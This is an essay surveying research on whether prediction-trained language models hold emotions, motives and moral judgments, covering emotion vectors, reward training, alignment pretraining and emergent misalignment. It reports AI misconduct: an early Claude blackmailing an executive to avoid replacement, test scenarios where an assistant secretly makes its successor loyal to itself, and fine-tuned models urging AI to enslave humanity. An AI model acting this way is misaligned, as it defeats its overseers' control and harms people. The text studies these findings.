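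The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its hidden states for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. They subtracted the average over all 171 emotions from each of these averages, then removed the directions along which hidden states varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues. They call the resulting direction for each emotion an emotion vector.

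These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, researchers varied only the amount of the painkiller Tylenol that a user said they had taken. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, Claude's internal state just before its reply moved towards "afraid" and away from "calm". The arrangement of the vectors also resembles how people rate emotions. The direction along which the vectors differ most, which accounts for 26 per cent of the variation, runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position along this direction had a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people found the emotion. Position along the next direction had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, or how intense the emotion is.

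To test whether the vectors affect what Claude prefers, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked it to choose between the two activities in each of 4,032 pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used in chess to rank players by their results. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when their descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and lower when they activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (−0.74).

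The researchers then steered the model along one emotion vector at a time while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been tied with another would then be preferred 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the better a vector had predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with it changed them (a correlation of 0.85).

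The vectors also affect behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, and it did so 22 per cent of the time. Steering it towards "desperate" increased the rate, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on such internal states. They state that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), also states that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything".

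Preferring an activity is also different from judging it right or wrong. Someone can hate formatting tables without thinking it immoral. The experiment shows that emotion vectors influence Claude's choices between activities, some of which are unethical, but it doesn't show that the vectors influence Claude's moral judgments.

### Whose emotion does a vector represent?

Constitutive sentimentalism requires a sentiment that belongs to the person judging, but the emotion vectors do not belong to anyone in particular. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, of Claude and of fictional characters. They also found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. Neither set was specific to the assistant, since both also appeared in dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2". The vectors mostly track whichever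 emotion helps to predict the next few words. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers found no convincing sign that the model has an emotional state that persists in this way. They note that a model could instead look up an earlier emotion when it needs it.

All of this is to be expected from a system that learned about emotion by predicting what many different people write. Sofroniew and colleagues think the vectors come largely from pretraining, and three other studies are relevant to that claim.

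Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the first part of the work on the base model Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories by Claude. The main direction again correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness (0.72). The correlation for arousal was 0.67, but it appeared only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Much of the arrangement was already present in the vectors that enter the network, before any layer has processed context. The correlation there was 0.48 for pleasantness and 0.18 for arousal, so part of what looks like a map of emotion reflects which words people use in similar ways.

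van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, examined two smaller post-trained models and found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 for pleasantness. Arousal depended on who had written the stories. It reached 0.45 with stories by one of the models but never exceeded 0.21 with stories by the other. Neither replication included steering, so they confirm the arrangement of the vectors but not their effects. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, did intervene in three small post-trained models, using messages such as "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today". Copying hidden states from one message to another had the largest effect in early layers for bad news and in middle to late layers for good news.

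### From representing valence to acting on it

A feeling usually affects whoever has it. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, looked for something similar in seven post-trained models. A model wrote short passages about its experience in two "zones" with meaningless names, such as Zone K7. The researchers then fed the passages back through the model and steered it towards a good or bad state during the passages about one zone. With steering off, they asked it which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, so the steering left a trace only in the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens.

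In five of the seven models, the preference for a zone rose with the strength of positive steering and fell with negative steering. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects. In another experiment, one model had a tool to cancel steering. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns when the steering was strongly negative, 7 per cent when it was random and 4 to 5 per cent when it was positive.

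Berg and Kaiser repeated the choice between zones with copies of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from different stages of training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, small after supervised fine-tuning, and emerged mainly during preference optimisation. The direction for good and bad states hardly changed over the same stages. So in this model, prediction was enough to produce a representation of valence, but the connection between that representation and choice developed mainly in later training. Sofroniew and colleagues report a smaller difference between the base and finished versions of Claude. Both had much the same preferences among the 64 activities, except that the finished model had a weaker preference for unsafe and unethical ones.

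Even in the post-trained models, the state did not behave like the model's own feeling. Steering changed the model's choice by about as much when the passages described visits by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visits. It also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. A diner who felt ill in a restaurant may avoid it, but wouldn't normally expect strangers to avoid it for that reason. The models seem to have recorded that the zone was good or bad for anyone. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies these states.

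### Emotion and moral verdicts in models

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 disputed situations from a Reddit forum, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and added different emotions to each. The narrator bought the puppy "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in another. Seven models rated how morally acceptable each version was from 1 to 7.

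Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, though not in every model. The largest shifts, of +1.21 and −1.15 points, came from a model with 8 billion parameters. For GPT-5.1, the shifts were only +0.12 and −0.24. The models also rated sets of reasonable and unreasonable claims from the ETHICS benchmark. For example, someone could reasonably expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their birthday, but not because they cheated on him. In up to 20 per cent of the sets, adding an emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones.

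Four people who rated 100 of the Reddit situations showed no such pattern. Their average rating rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and by 0.25 with negative ones. But each person rated all three versions of a situation, whereas the models rated every version separately, so the people may have noticed that only the emotion had changed and tried to be consistent.

These results differ from the effect of a foul smell on human judges because the emotion here belongs to the narrator, not the judge. A narrator's feelings can be relevant to a moral judgment. Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is unpleasant, and relief could lower them. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse acknowledges a wrong, while relief implies that the narrator had expected trouble. Steering a model along an emotion vector while it judged an unchanged story would be a closer counterpart to the smell.

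*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes how GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 responded to harmless but offensive acts like those Haidt used. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do. Their wrongness ratings depended on how much an act would bother someone, not on how harmful they rated it. Haidt attributes the same pattern in people to gut reactions. As an agent, GPT-5 still condemned the acts but often helped users carry them out. It always refused in a comparison case where the user had openly malicious aims.

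If these models feel nothing, they reproduce the pattern of people's intuitive judgments without feeling, so the pattern alone is poor evidence that whoever produces it has feelings. This does not refute the claim that feelings cause these judgments in people, because the models learned from writers whose judgments may well have come from their feelings.

The evidence bears differently on the constitutive claim, because it shows that "feeling" is ambiguous. Many recent philosophers who identify moral judgments with attitudes define those attitudes by the role they play, since moral thoughts share no single feel. For Simon Blackburn, someone who disapproves of pollution wants not to pollute, would prefer to keep that desire, and dislikes it when others lack it. If premise 2 of the sentimentalist argument requires only an attitude like this, then premise 3 must be that models lack such attitudes,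 and researchers can investigate whether they do. If premise 3 is about conscious experience, then premise 2 must require conscious experience too, which Blackburn's account doesn't support.

On the functional reading, premise 3 is plausible for a base model, which represents the disapproval of whichever writer it is predicting and stops when the next document begins. The premise is less plausible for an assistant, because training has given it a fairly stable character with preferences of its own. For the possession claim, Oliver-Skuse requires thinkers to respond to their own emotions, whereas the models that Saim and Jiang tested moved from someone else's emotion to an evaluation.

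### Feeling as a prediction about the body

Premise 3 might be true only because of what the training data leave out. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argue that the brain constantly predicts signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart and gut, and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Seth argues that an emotional feeling is the brain's best guess about what is causing these signals. Barrett adds that the brain interprets the signals with concepts learned from other people, so a racing heart can be fear before an exam and excitement at a party. Sofroniew and colleagues see some resemblance between this theory and the way a model learns about emotions from language and culture.

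If feeling is a kind of prediction, a language model has learned many of the concepts but has no bodily signals to apply them to. Developers could then supply the missing data by adding recordings of heartbeats, hormone levels and breathing to the training text.

A brain predicts the state of its body in order to control it. It predicts a temperature of about 37°C, and when the body cools, it makes the muscles shiver until the temperature matches the prediction. But a network trained on hospital recordings would only forecast what happened next. Its training objective would not favor recovery over death, and its prediction error would be low after a patient's heart stopped, because a flat line is very easy to predict.

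Defenders of these theories can answer that the brain's targets are themselves predictions, which an organism makes true by acting. If prediction includes this, feeling might need only prediction and a body. But prediction in pretraining is narrower, because the data are fixed and only the model's probabilities can change. A network that forecasts heartbeats would need a body whose condition it could affect, and training to keep that condition within certain limits, before it had anything like feeling as Seth or Barrett describes it.

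## Whether norms require reward or motivation

A person who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong usually starts to eat less of it, whereas becoming convinced that Vienna is in Austria rarely changes what a person does. Many philosophers think that a link with action is part of what makes a judgment moral, whether or not any feeling comes with it. If they are right, a system that only predicts might describe norms perfectly and still make no moral judgments, because it has no motive to follow those norms.

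### From judgment to motive

Motivational internalism is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat moved not to do it. The motive may be weak, and a stronger desire may defeat it. As Bromwich (2013) explains, internalists can treat the judgment either as a belief or as something more like a desire. Their view leads to a short argument about text-trained models:

1. Whoever sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat moved not to do it.
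2. A system trained only to predict text is not moved to do or avoid anything.
3. So such a system does not judge any act wrong.

Feeling plays no part in this argument. A robot that felt nothing could still make moral judgments, provided that they moved it to act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the case for premise 1 with two people arguing about abortion. Jones thinks it is wrong and has joined protests outside a clinic. If Thomson persuades Jones that abortion is permissible, we expect Jones to stop protesting. Michael Smith argues that internalism best explains why motives change so reliably when judgments do. Externalists, who think that moral judgments motivate people only with the help of a further desire, must identify that desire. Smith thinks it could only be a desire to do whatever is right, and objects that good people care directly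 about things like justice and their friends' welfare. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that people can have both kinds of concern. Wanting to be moral may lead someone to help a neighbour, and the wish to help can later persist without the desire to be moral.

Premise 2 is plausible because beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. If you believe there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, you should change the belief. But if you want milk there and there isn't any, the desire isn't mistaken, and you can go and buy some. Pretraining is like the belief case because it changes the model to fit the text, never the reverse. A base model's output can affect the world once people use the model, but pretraining did not select that output for its effects.

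Some philosophers, including John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon, think that a moral belief can motivate without any prior desire. On their view, the lack of a reward signal doesn't show that a model has no moral motives. But they would expect a system with moral beliefs to be moved by them, at least in normal conditions. A base model doesn't seem to meet this expectation, since it continues a burglar's memoir as readily as a saint's.

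### The amoralist

Externalists reject premise 1. Their main example is the amoralist, who agrees that tax evasion is wrong, understands what that means, and evades tax without reluctance. We seem able to imagine such a person, so externalists conclude that someone can judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Internalists answer that the amoralist uses "wrong" only in what R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call wrong. For example, an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may tell the judge that the crime was "wrong" in this sense.

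A base model's use of "wrong" looks like an extreme case of this, since it learned the word by predicting how other people use it. But unlike the criminal, who is hiding a view of their own, a base model has no settled view to contrast with the ones it reproduces.

Some amoralists are harder for internalists to explain away. Suppose someone works for 20 years to help the sick and poor, then decides they have done enough and loses all motivation to continue. They still think they ought to continue, and they aren't depressed or insincere. To allow for such cases, some philosophers have weakened internalism so that a moral judgment needs only a suitable connection with other judgments that do motivate. For the aid worker, these could be their own earlier judgments. Jon Tresan considers a version in which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's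 community.

The communal version might let a text-trained model make moral judgments without any motive of its own, because the people who wrote its training text were often moved by their moral judgments. The model would depend on those people much as a speaker inherits the reference of "Peano" from other speakers. But it is unclear whether learning from a community's books is enough to make the model a member of that community. Tresan's condition also applies only to something that already counts as a believer.

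### Patients who do not act on their judgments

The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks that some real people are counterexamples to internalism. *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) discusses patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which also affected judgments about smothering a baby to save a village. These patients reason about morals at a normal level and give the usual answers, but they often fail to act accordingly. They also lack the normal skin conductance response to emotionally charged material, which Roskies takes as a sign that they are not motivated.

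Internalists could say that moral judgments motivate only people who are practically rational. Roskies replies that if being practically rational means wanting to do what one judges best, the claim is true by definition and is not specific to morality. If internalists claim more than that, the patients are counterexamples.

Critics have questioned almost every part of this description. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that the patients have moral motives, and Jesse Prinz finds the evidence about their emotions indecisive. The skin test is an indirect measure, and internalism requires only a slight motive, which a stronger impulse could override.

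Michael Cholbi suggested instead that the patients reason from moral claims without believing them. Roskies (2006) replies in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that this can't explain their answers. Someone can accept "if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them" without a view on slavery. But to answer "Is it wrong to sell people?", they also need to accept that enslaving people is wrong, or something like it. The patients answer such questions as other people do. Cholbi's alternative is that the patients only suppose what others believe, and Roskies asks what besides internalism could justify calling these states suppositions.

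Even if Roskies is right about the patients, they are an imperfect comparison for a system that has never had a motive. Roskies proposes that people need the damaged region to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, just as people with damage to the hippocampus struggle to form new memories but keep many old ones. This would explain why damage in early life prevents people from learning moral concepts. A base model is in some ways more like a person with early damage than like someone who lost their motives as an adult. But these findings concern how human brains learn, and a network could possibly acquire the same concepts in another way.

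### Reward training as Bayesian updating

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever gets a high score, so it seems an obvious way to add the missing motive. However, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the usual way of training chatbots with rewards is closer to prediction than it looks.

Developers first ask people to compare pairs of responses, and use the answers to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is

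P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, but penalise it for drifting away from the model it started as. Training tries to maximise

J(p) = Σ p(x)r(x) − β Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p₀(x)], with both sums running over all responses x

Here p₀(x) is the probability that the starting model gives to response x, p(x) is the probability after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities become more different.

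Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give all the probability to the highest-scoring response. Korbak's blog version of the argument, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, includes an experiment in which a text earned a point if it contained the word "Paris". One mention was enough, but the model learned to repeat the word as often as possible.

With the penalty, the best possible model is

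p(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. If we call this model p*, the objective can be rewritten as

J(p) = β log Z − β Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p*(x)]

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is a penalty for differing from p*, so J is highest when p equals p*.

Suppose someone asks what to do with a wallet they have found, and there are only two possible responses. With β = 1, the calculation is:

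| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| "Hand it in" | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.65 |

Leaving the model unchanged gives J = 0.4, because it gets the reward of 2 a fifth of the time and there is no penalty. Always answering "Hand it in" gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, so J is 0.39. The mixture in the last column has an average reward of 1.30 and a penalty of 0.47, which gives J = 0.82, the highest possible value.

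Korbak and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as Bayesian updating. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. The prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "Keep it". The evidence favours "Hand it in" by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the final odds are about 1.85 to 1 in favour of handing it in. A weaker penalty gives the evidence more weight, so lowering β to 0.5 raises the probability of "Hand it in" to 0.93.

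The formula multiplies the starting probabilities, so the result depends heavily on them. If the starting model gave "Hand it in" a probability of 0.001, the same reward would raise it only to about 0.007. A response with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward without the penalty ruins a model, while methods that fit a target distribution without maximising reward work about as well as the usual approach. They infer that the usual approach succeeds because it fits a target distribution. Ordinary prediction also fits a distribution, that of the training text. On this view, preference training changes the target without adding a fundamentally different kind of learning.

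Several readers of the blog post disagreed. One argued that a system making a decision should choose the option that looks best, rather than pick one at random with probability proportional to a score. On that view, staying close to web text is a temporary measure until developers can write better rewards. Korbak replied that the right approach depends on whether we want a decision-maker or a model of how texts are distributed.

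The comparison with inference is also less straightforward when a system acts repeatedly, because the simple formula treats every response as a single finished act. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu point out in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that an agent has to consider how its actions will affect what it later observes and the rewards it receives. For example, it may be worth looking for an address inside the wallet before deciding what to do with it.

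### Where the reward comes from

The Bayesian formula works for any reward. If "Keep it" earned 2 and "Hand it in" earned nothing, the same calculation would give "Keep it" a probability of 0.97. Somebody has to choose the standard r, and the "evidence" in Korbak's version is an assumption that the model does well by that standard, rather than an observation such as a fingerprint in a criminal trial.

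Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model as given, although it is only a rough guide to what people want. In two studies they cite, raters agreed with each other just 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Raters may also differ from the general population, and they follow guidelines that developers write.

In preference training, the reward model learns by predicting which response a person will prefer. If it scores "Hand it in" 2 and the other response about the wallet 0, it predicts that a rater will prefer "Hand it in" 88 per cent of the time. On its own, it resembles the anthropologist who can predict what a village will condemn. Developers go beyond prediction when they use its scores to make the preferred responses more likely, and they could use the same scores to make those responses less likely.

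The formula can also be run backwards. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, note that for almost any two models, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second. In Korbak's notation, it is

r(x) = β log [p₂(x)/p₁(x)] + a constant

For the wallet, this recovers a reward difference of exactly 2. But it would derive some reward from any change in a model's probabilities, including one caused by further training on cookery books. So the fact that a model can be described as having learned a reward doesn't show that it has a motive.

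Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate reward. It holds that organisms always act to make their own expectations come true, as they do when they shiver. Korbak and colleagues mention it as a broader version of their own approach, in which an agent tries to match a distribution that represents desired behaviour.

However, a person who is shivering may know that their temperature has fallen. The "expectation" of 37°C is a target and has the direction of fit of a desire. If an agent's target makes being warm 7.4 times as probable as being cold, it plays the same role as a reward of 2 (the natural log of 7.4) for being warm. Active inference also doesn't explain why the target is 37°C and not 20°C. Evolution explains the target for body temperature, but the theory doesn't explain why an agent would "expect" to return lost wallets.

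### Reward models inherit preferences from base models

The reward depends both on the people who compare responses and on the existing language model from which developers usually build the reward model. Christian and colleagues found that a reward model keeps some of that language model's leanings. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. One reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", while another that the same developer built on Meta's Llama with the same preference data favoured forms of "Freedom".

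To see how general this was, the researchers tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, using a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "skills") or communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The Llama and Gemma base models, which had not yet had any preference training, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

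They then trained their own reward models from small post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for each. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but one remained between the Llama and Gemma models and those based on Alibaba's Qwen.

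Single-word answers are a narrow test of values, and a preference for "Love" over "Freedom" is far from a moral code. But the results make it harder to treat reward as separate from prediction, because what a model learned by predicting text can influence the reward meant to correct it.

### Changing conduct by changing the text

If pretraining affects which conduct a model favours, changing the training text should change that conduct without any reward. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced important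 decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant is designing its successor. It can make the new system follow its developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action:

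| Training text about AI | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI, and the effect carried over to scenarios that the added documents did not cover. Many of these documents described an AI that considered the bad option and explained why it chose the good one. That may be why adding them worked better, since removing discussion of AI left the model with few examples of how an AI should handle such decisions.

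The difference persisted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When they prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one with ordinary text. The model with bad examples also did better than the one with ordinary text at this stage, perhaps because its early exposure to bad conduct made that conduct easier to train away.

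The experiments used small models, questions with two options, and only one trained model per condition. A base model's choice is also a prediction about how "an AI assistant" would act, which may not reflect any motive of its own. But the difference between predicting an action and being motivated to take it matters less for a system that acts by producing text than it would for a person. If someone connects the model to a computer, predicting that the assistant would copy a file can be enough to copy it.

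Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach a model to care about animals through next-token prediction. They continued training a post-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 2,500 invented reports and policy documents. The documents described sensible institutions that took animal welfare into account and got better results, but never stated that anyone ought to care about animals. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

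On a test of reasoning about animals, the model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent and the one trained on answers scored 40.4 per cent. In a related experiment, training on documents about animals also led to higher scores for compassion towards people than training on documents about urban density. However, the documents contained far more text to learn from, about 5.1 million tokens against 0.19 million in the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the test, so it may have favoured its own way of writing about animals.

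The gain also faded with further training. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent, and after 5,000 they did not differ significantly. This conflicts with Tice and colleagues' findings on later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order may matter, because they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before post-training.

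### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can change its behavior in other areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or declared that AI should enslave humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

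This was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model by prediction, with no reward. A likely explanation is that the examples share a hidden cause, and a model that infers it can predict them better, as with a model that tracks whether a text is truthful. Suppose that before training, the model assigns a 99 per cent probability that the assistant is helpful and secretly inserts a flaw in one task in 1,000, and a 1 per cent probability that it is malicious and does so in half of its tasks. By Bayes' rule, a single secret flaw raises the probability that the assistant is malicious to 83 per cent. Flaws that the user asked for are no evidence of malice, because a helpful assistant would supply them too.

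Real fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but this account explains why the effect spreads. The model has learned from ordinary text that someone who sabotages a customer's code is also likely to give harmful advice. GPT-4o had already been through post-training, so the experiment shows how prediction can change an assistant's character, but it doesn't show how a base model could acquire one. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

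These experiments count against the claim that only reward can change a model's conduct. They are weaker evidence that a model trained by prediction has a motive. An internalist could say the model has only learned which character to portray, although a character it portrays in every conversation starts to look more like a disposition of the model itself.

### Where researchers think motives come from

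Several researchers accept that prediction teaches a great deal about the world but still look elsewhere for motives. David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that systems should learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards that measure the consequences of their actions. For example, people who have eaten a cake can report how it tasted, while someone who has only read the recipe has to guess. Such rewards provide the feedback from the world that Sutton thinks language models lack. But someone still has to decide how much taste matters compared with the eater's health. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could set broad goals and give feedback on how well the system meets them, which makes people's judgments part of the reward again.

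Yann LeCun's 2022 design for an autonomous system puts knowledge and motives in separate modules. A world model, trained by prediction, estimates what will happen if the system takes a given action. A cost module measures how bad each outcome would be, partly through built-in drives comparable to pain and hunger, and partly through a trained component that estimates future costs. The system chooses actions that it predicts will keep the cost low. In this design, a better world model makes the system more effective at achieving the outcomes the cost module favours, whether those outcomes are good or bad.

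Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, thinks human norms depend on innate social drives. In his view, the cortex learns about the world largely from scratch, while older structures such as the hypothalamus supply the rewards. One drive makes us feel good when people we care about are happy. Another makes us feel good when people we admire approve of us, even if we only imagine their approval. This second drive would help explain why someone might return a wallet when nobody is watching.

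Byrnes also points out that base models, unlike people, output what they predict. An employee who predicts that the boss is about to shout, for example, does not start shouting. Pretraining can therefore give a model behaviour that depends on social drives in people, without giving it those drives. This fits the results of Tice and colleagues, whose models behaved better after training on descriptions of good behaviour.

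Beren Millidge gave prediction a larger role in human values in a 2023 essay, which argued that values such as justice are mostly concepts people learn through language and culture, since they are too abstract for evolution to have built in directly. In this view, reward then ties these concepts to behaviour. Research on language models offers some support for this view. Base models already have directions for moral categories, and in the experiment with good and bad "zones", a base model represented valence, but the connection to choice appeared mainly after preference optimisation.

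Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts that language models absorb human values from text but denies that they have goals of their own. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and evolution has given them quick ways to tell good from bad, such as the taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A language model doesn't have to keep itself alive, and Heylighen argues that its goals come from its users' prompts. This may be right about where animals' values come from, but a system can act as if it had a goal without having evolved one. For example, an early version of Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being replaced.

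### Knowing values and caring about them

Matthew Barnett and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about how much it matters that models know human values. Barnett wrote in 2023 that some earlier work on AI safety had treated specifying human values for a machine as very hard. By then, GPT-4 could judge ordinary situations about as well as most people, and developers could consult those judgments or train other systems on them. He concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than expected. He did not claim that a system that knows human values must also act on them.

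Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that he had never expected a highly intelligent machine to be ignorant of what people want. He argued that such a machine would learn to predict what people want because this is useful for almost any goal, including deceiving them, and that the hard part is getting the machine to care. Barnett answered that it still helps to have human values in a usable form before machines become that powerful, because developers can use them as a training target.

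They disagree partly about history, but both distinguish knowing a norm from caring about it, and the training experiments bear on how separable the two are. In LeCun's design they are fully separable, because developers could replace the cost module without changing the world model. They are harder to separate in a language model. Emergent misalignment shows that training on a few thousand examples can change an assistant's conduct in many areas at once, because the model has learned from text how different kinds of conduct are connected. These connections make honesty and kindness easier to teach, since developers don't have to cover each situation separately, but they also make good conduct easier to lose, because the model can use the same knowledge to portray a consistently malicious character.

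An externalist would call Yudkowsky's machine an amoralist, because it knows what is wrong but is not moved by that knowledge. An internalist would say that it makes no moral judgments and only predicts ours accurately. The machine would behave the same way under either description, so choosing between them would not make it safer.

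## What understanding a norm requires beyond the right verdict

A system can reach the right moral judgment for the wrong reasons. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is okay to secretly read a partner's private messages, and it says no. It may have answered that way because reading them would betray the partner's trust, or only because questions containing "secretly" usually get the answer no. A chatbot that relied on the word would also condemn secretly planning a surprise party.

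*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). Competence is hard to test because the models' training data includes the standard test questions and what experts wrote about them. Verdicts also depend on many details, only some of which are relevant, and moral standards differ between cultures. Joshua May, a co-author, thinks no current system is morally competent but future ones might be.

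People can also have the right verdict without the reasons. In an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises it raises moral questions. She asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know eating meat is wrong, but denies that she understands why. For Hills, moral understanding includes being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. Eleanor would have to ask her friend again to find out whether eating oysters is wrong. Critics such as Paulina Sliwa reply that asking a better judge is often the responsible thing to do.

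A text-trained model learns only from what people have written, so a correct verdict could just repeat one from the text. This doesn't rule out understanding, since people learn mathematics from books, and the text contains explanations as well as verdicts.

### Five capacities

Hills's abilities concern why an act is right or wrong. Someone who understands a norm should also be able to distinguish the norm from reports about it, and to change it if it turns out to be mistaken. That suggests five capacities, each of which has a counterpart for concepts and propositions:

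| Capacity | Norm: keep your promises | Concept: fish | Proposition: Vienna is in Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters | Seeing, unprompted, that a change of plan would break a promise | Spotting a fish in a cluttered scene | Finding the facts in a long document that bear on where Vienna is |
| Explaining why | Saying why breaking this promise would be wrong | Saying what makes a salmon a fish | Giving evidence that Vienna is in Austria |
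| Handling new cases | Judging a promise to someone who has since died | Classifying an unfamiliar sea creature | Working out which country's laws apply in Vienna |
| Separating reports from commitments | Distinguishing "people think promises bind" from "promises bind" | Distinguishing what sailors call fish from what fish are | Distinguishing "most people believe it" from "it is true" |
| Revising under criticism | Making an exception for promises made under threat | No longer counting whales as fish | Changing one's mind after seeing a reliable map |

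The last two rows are harder for norms. A biologist can settle an argument about whales by examining one, but someone who objects to a moral rule has to appeal to other moral judgments or to what the rule is for.

### Noticing what matters

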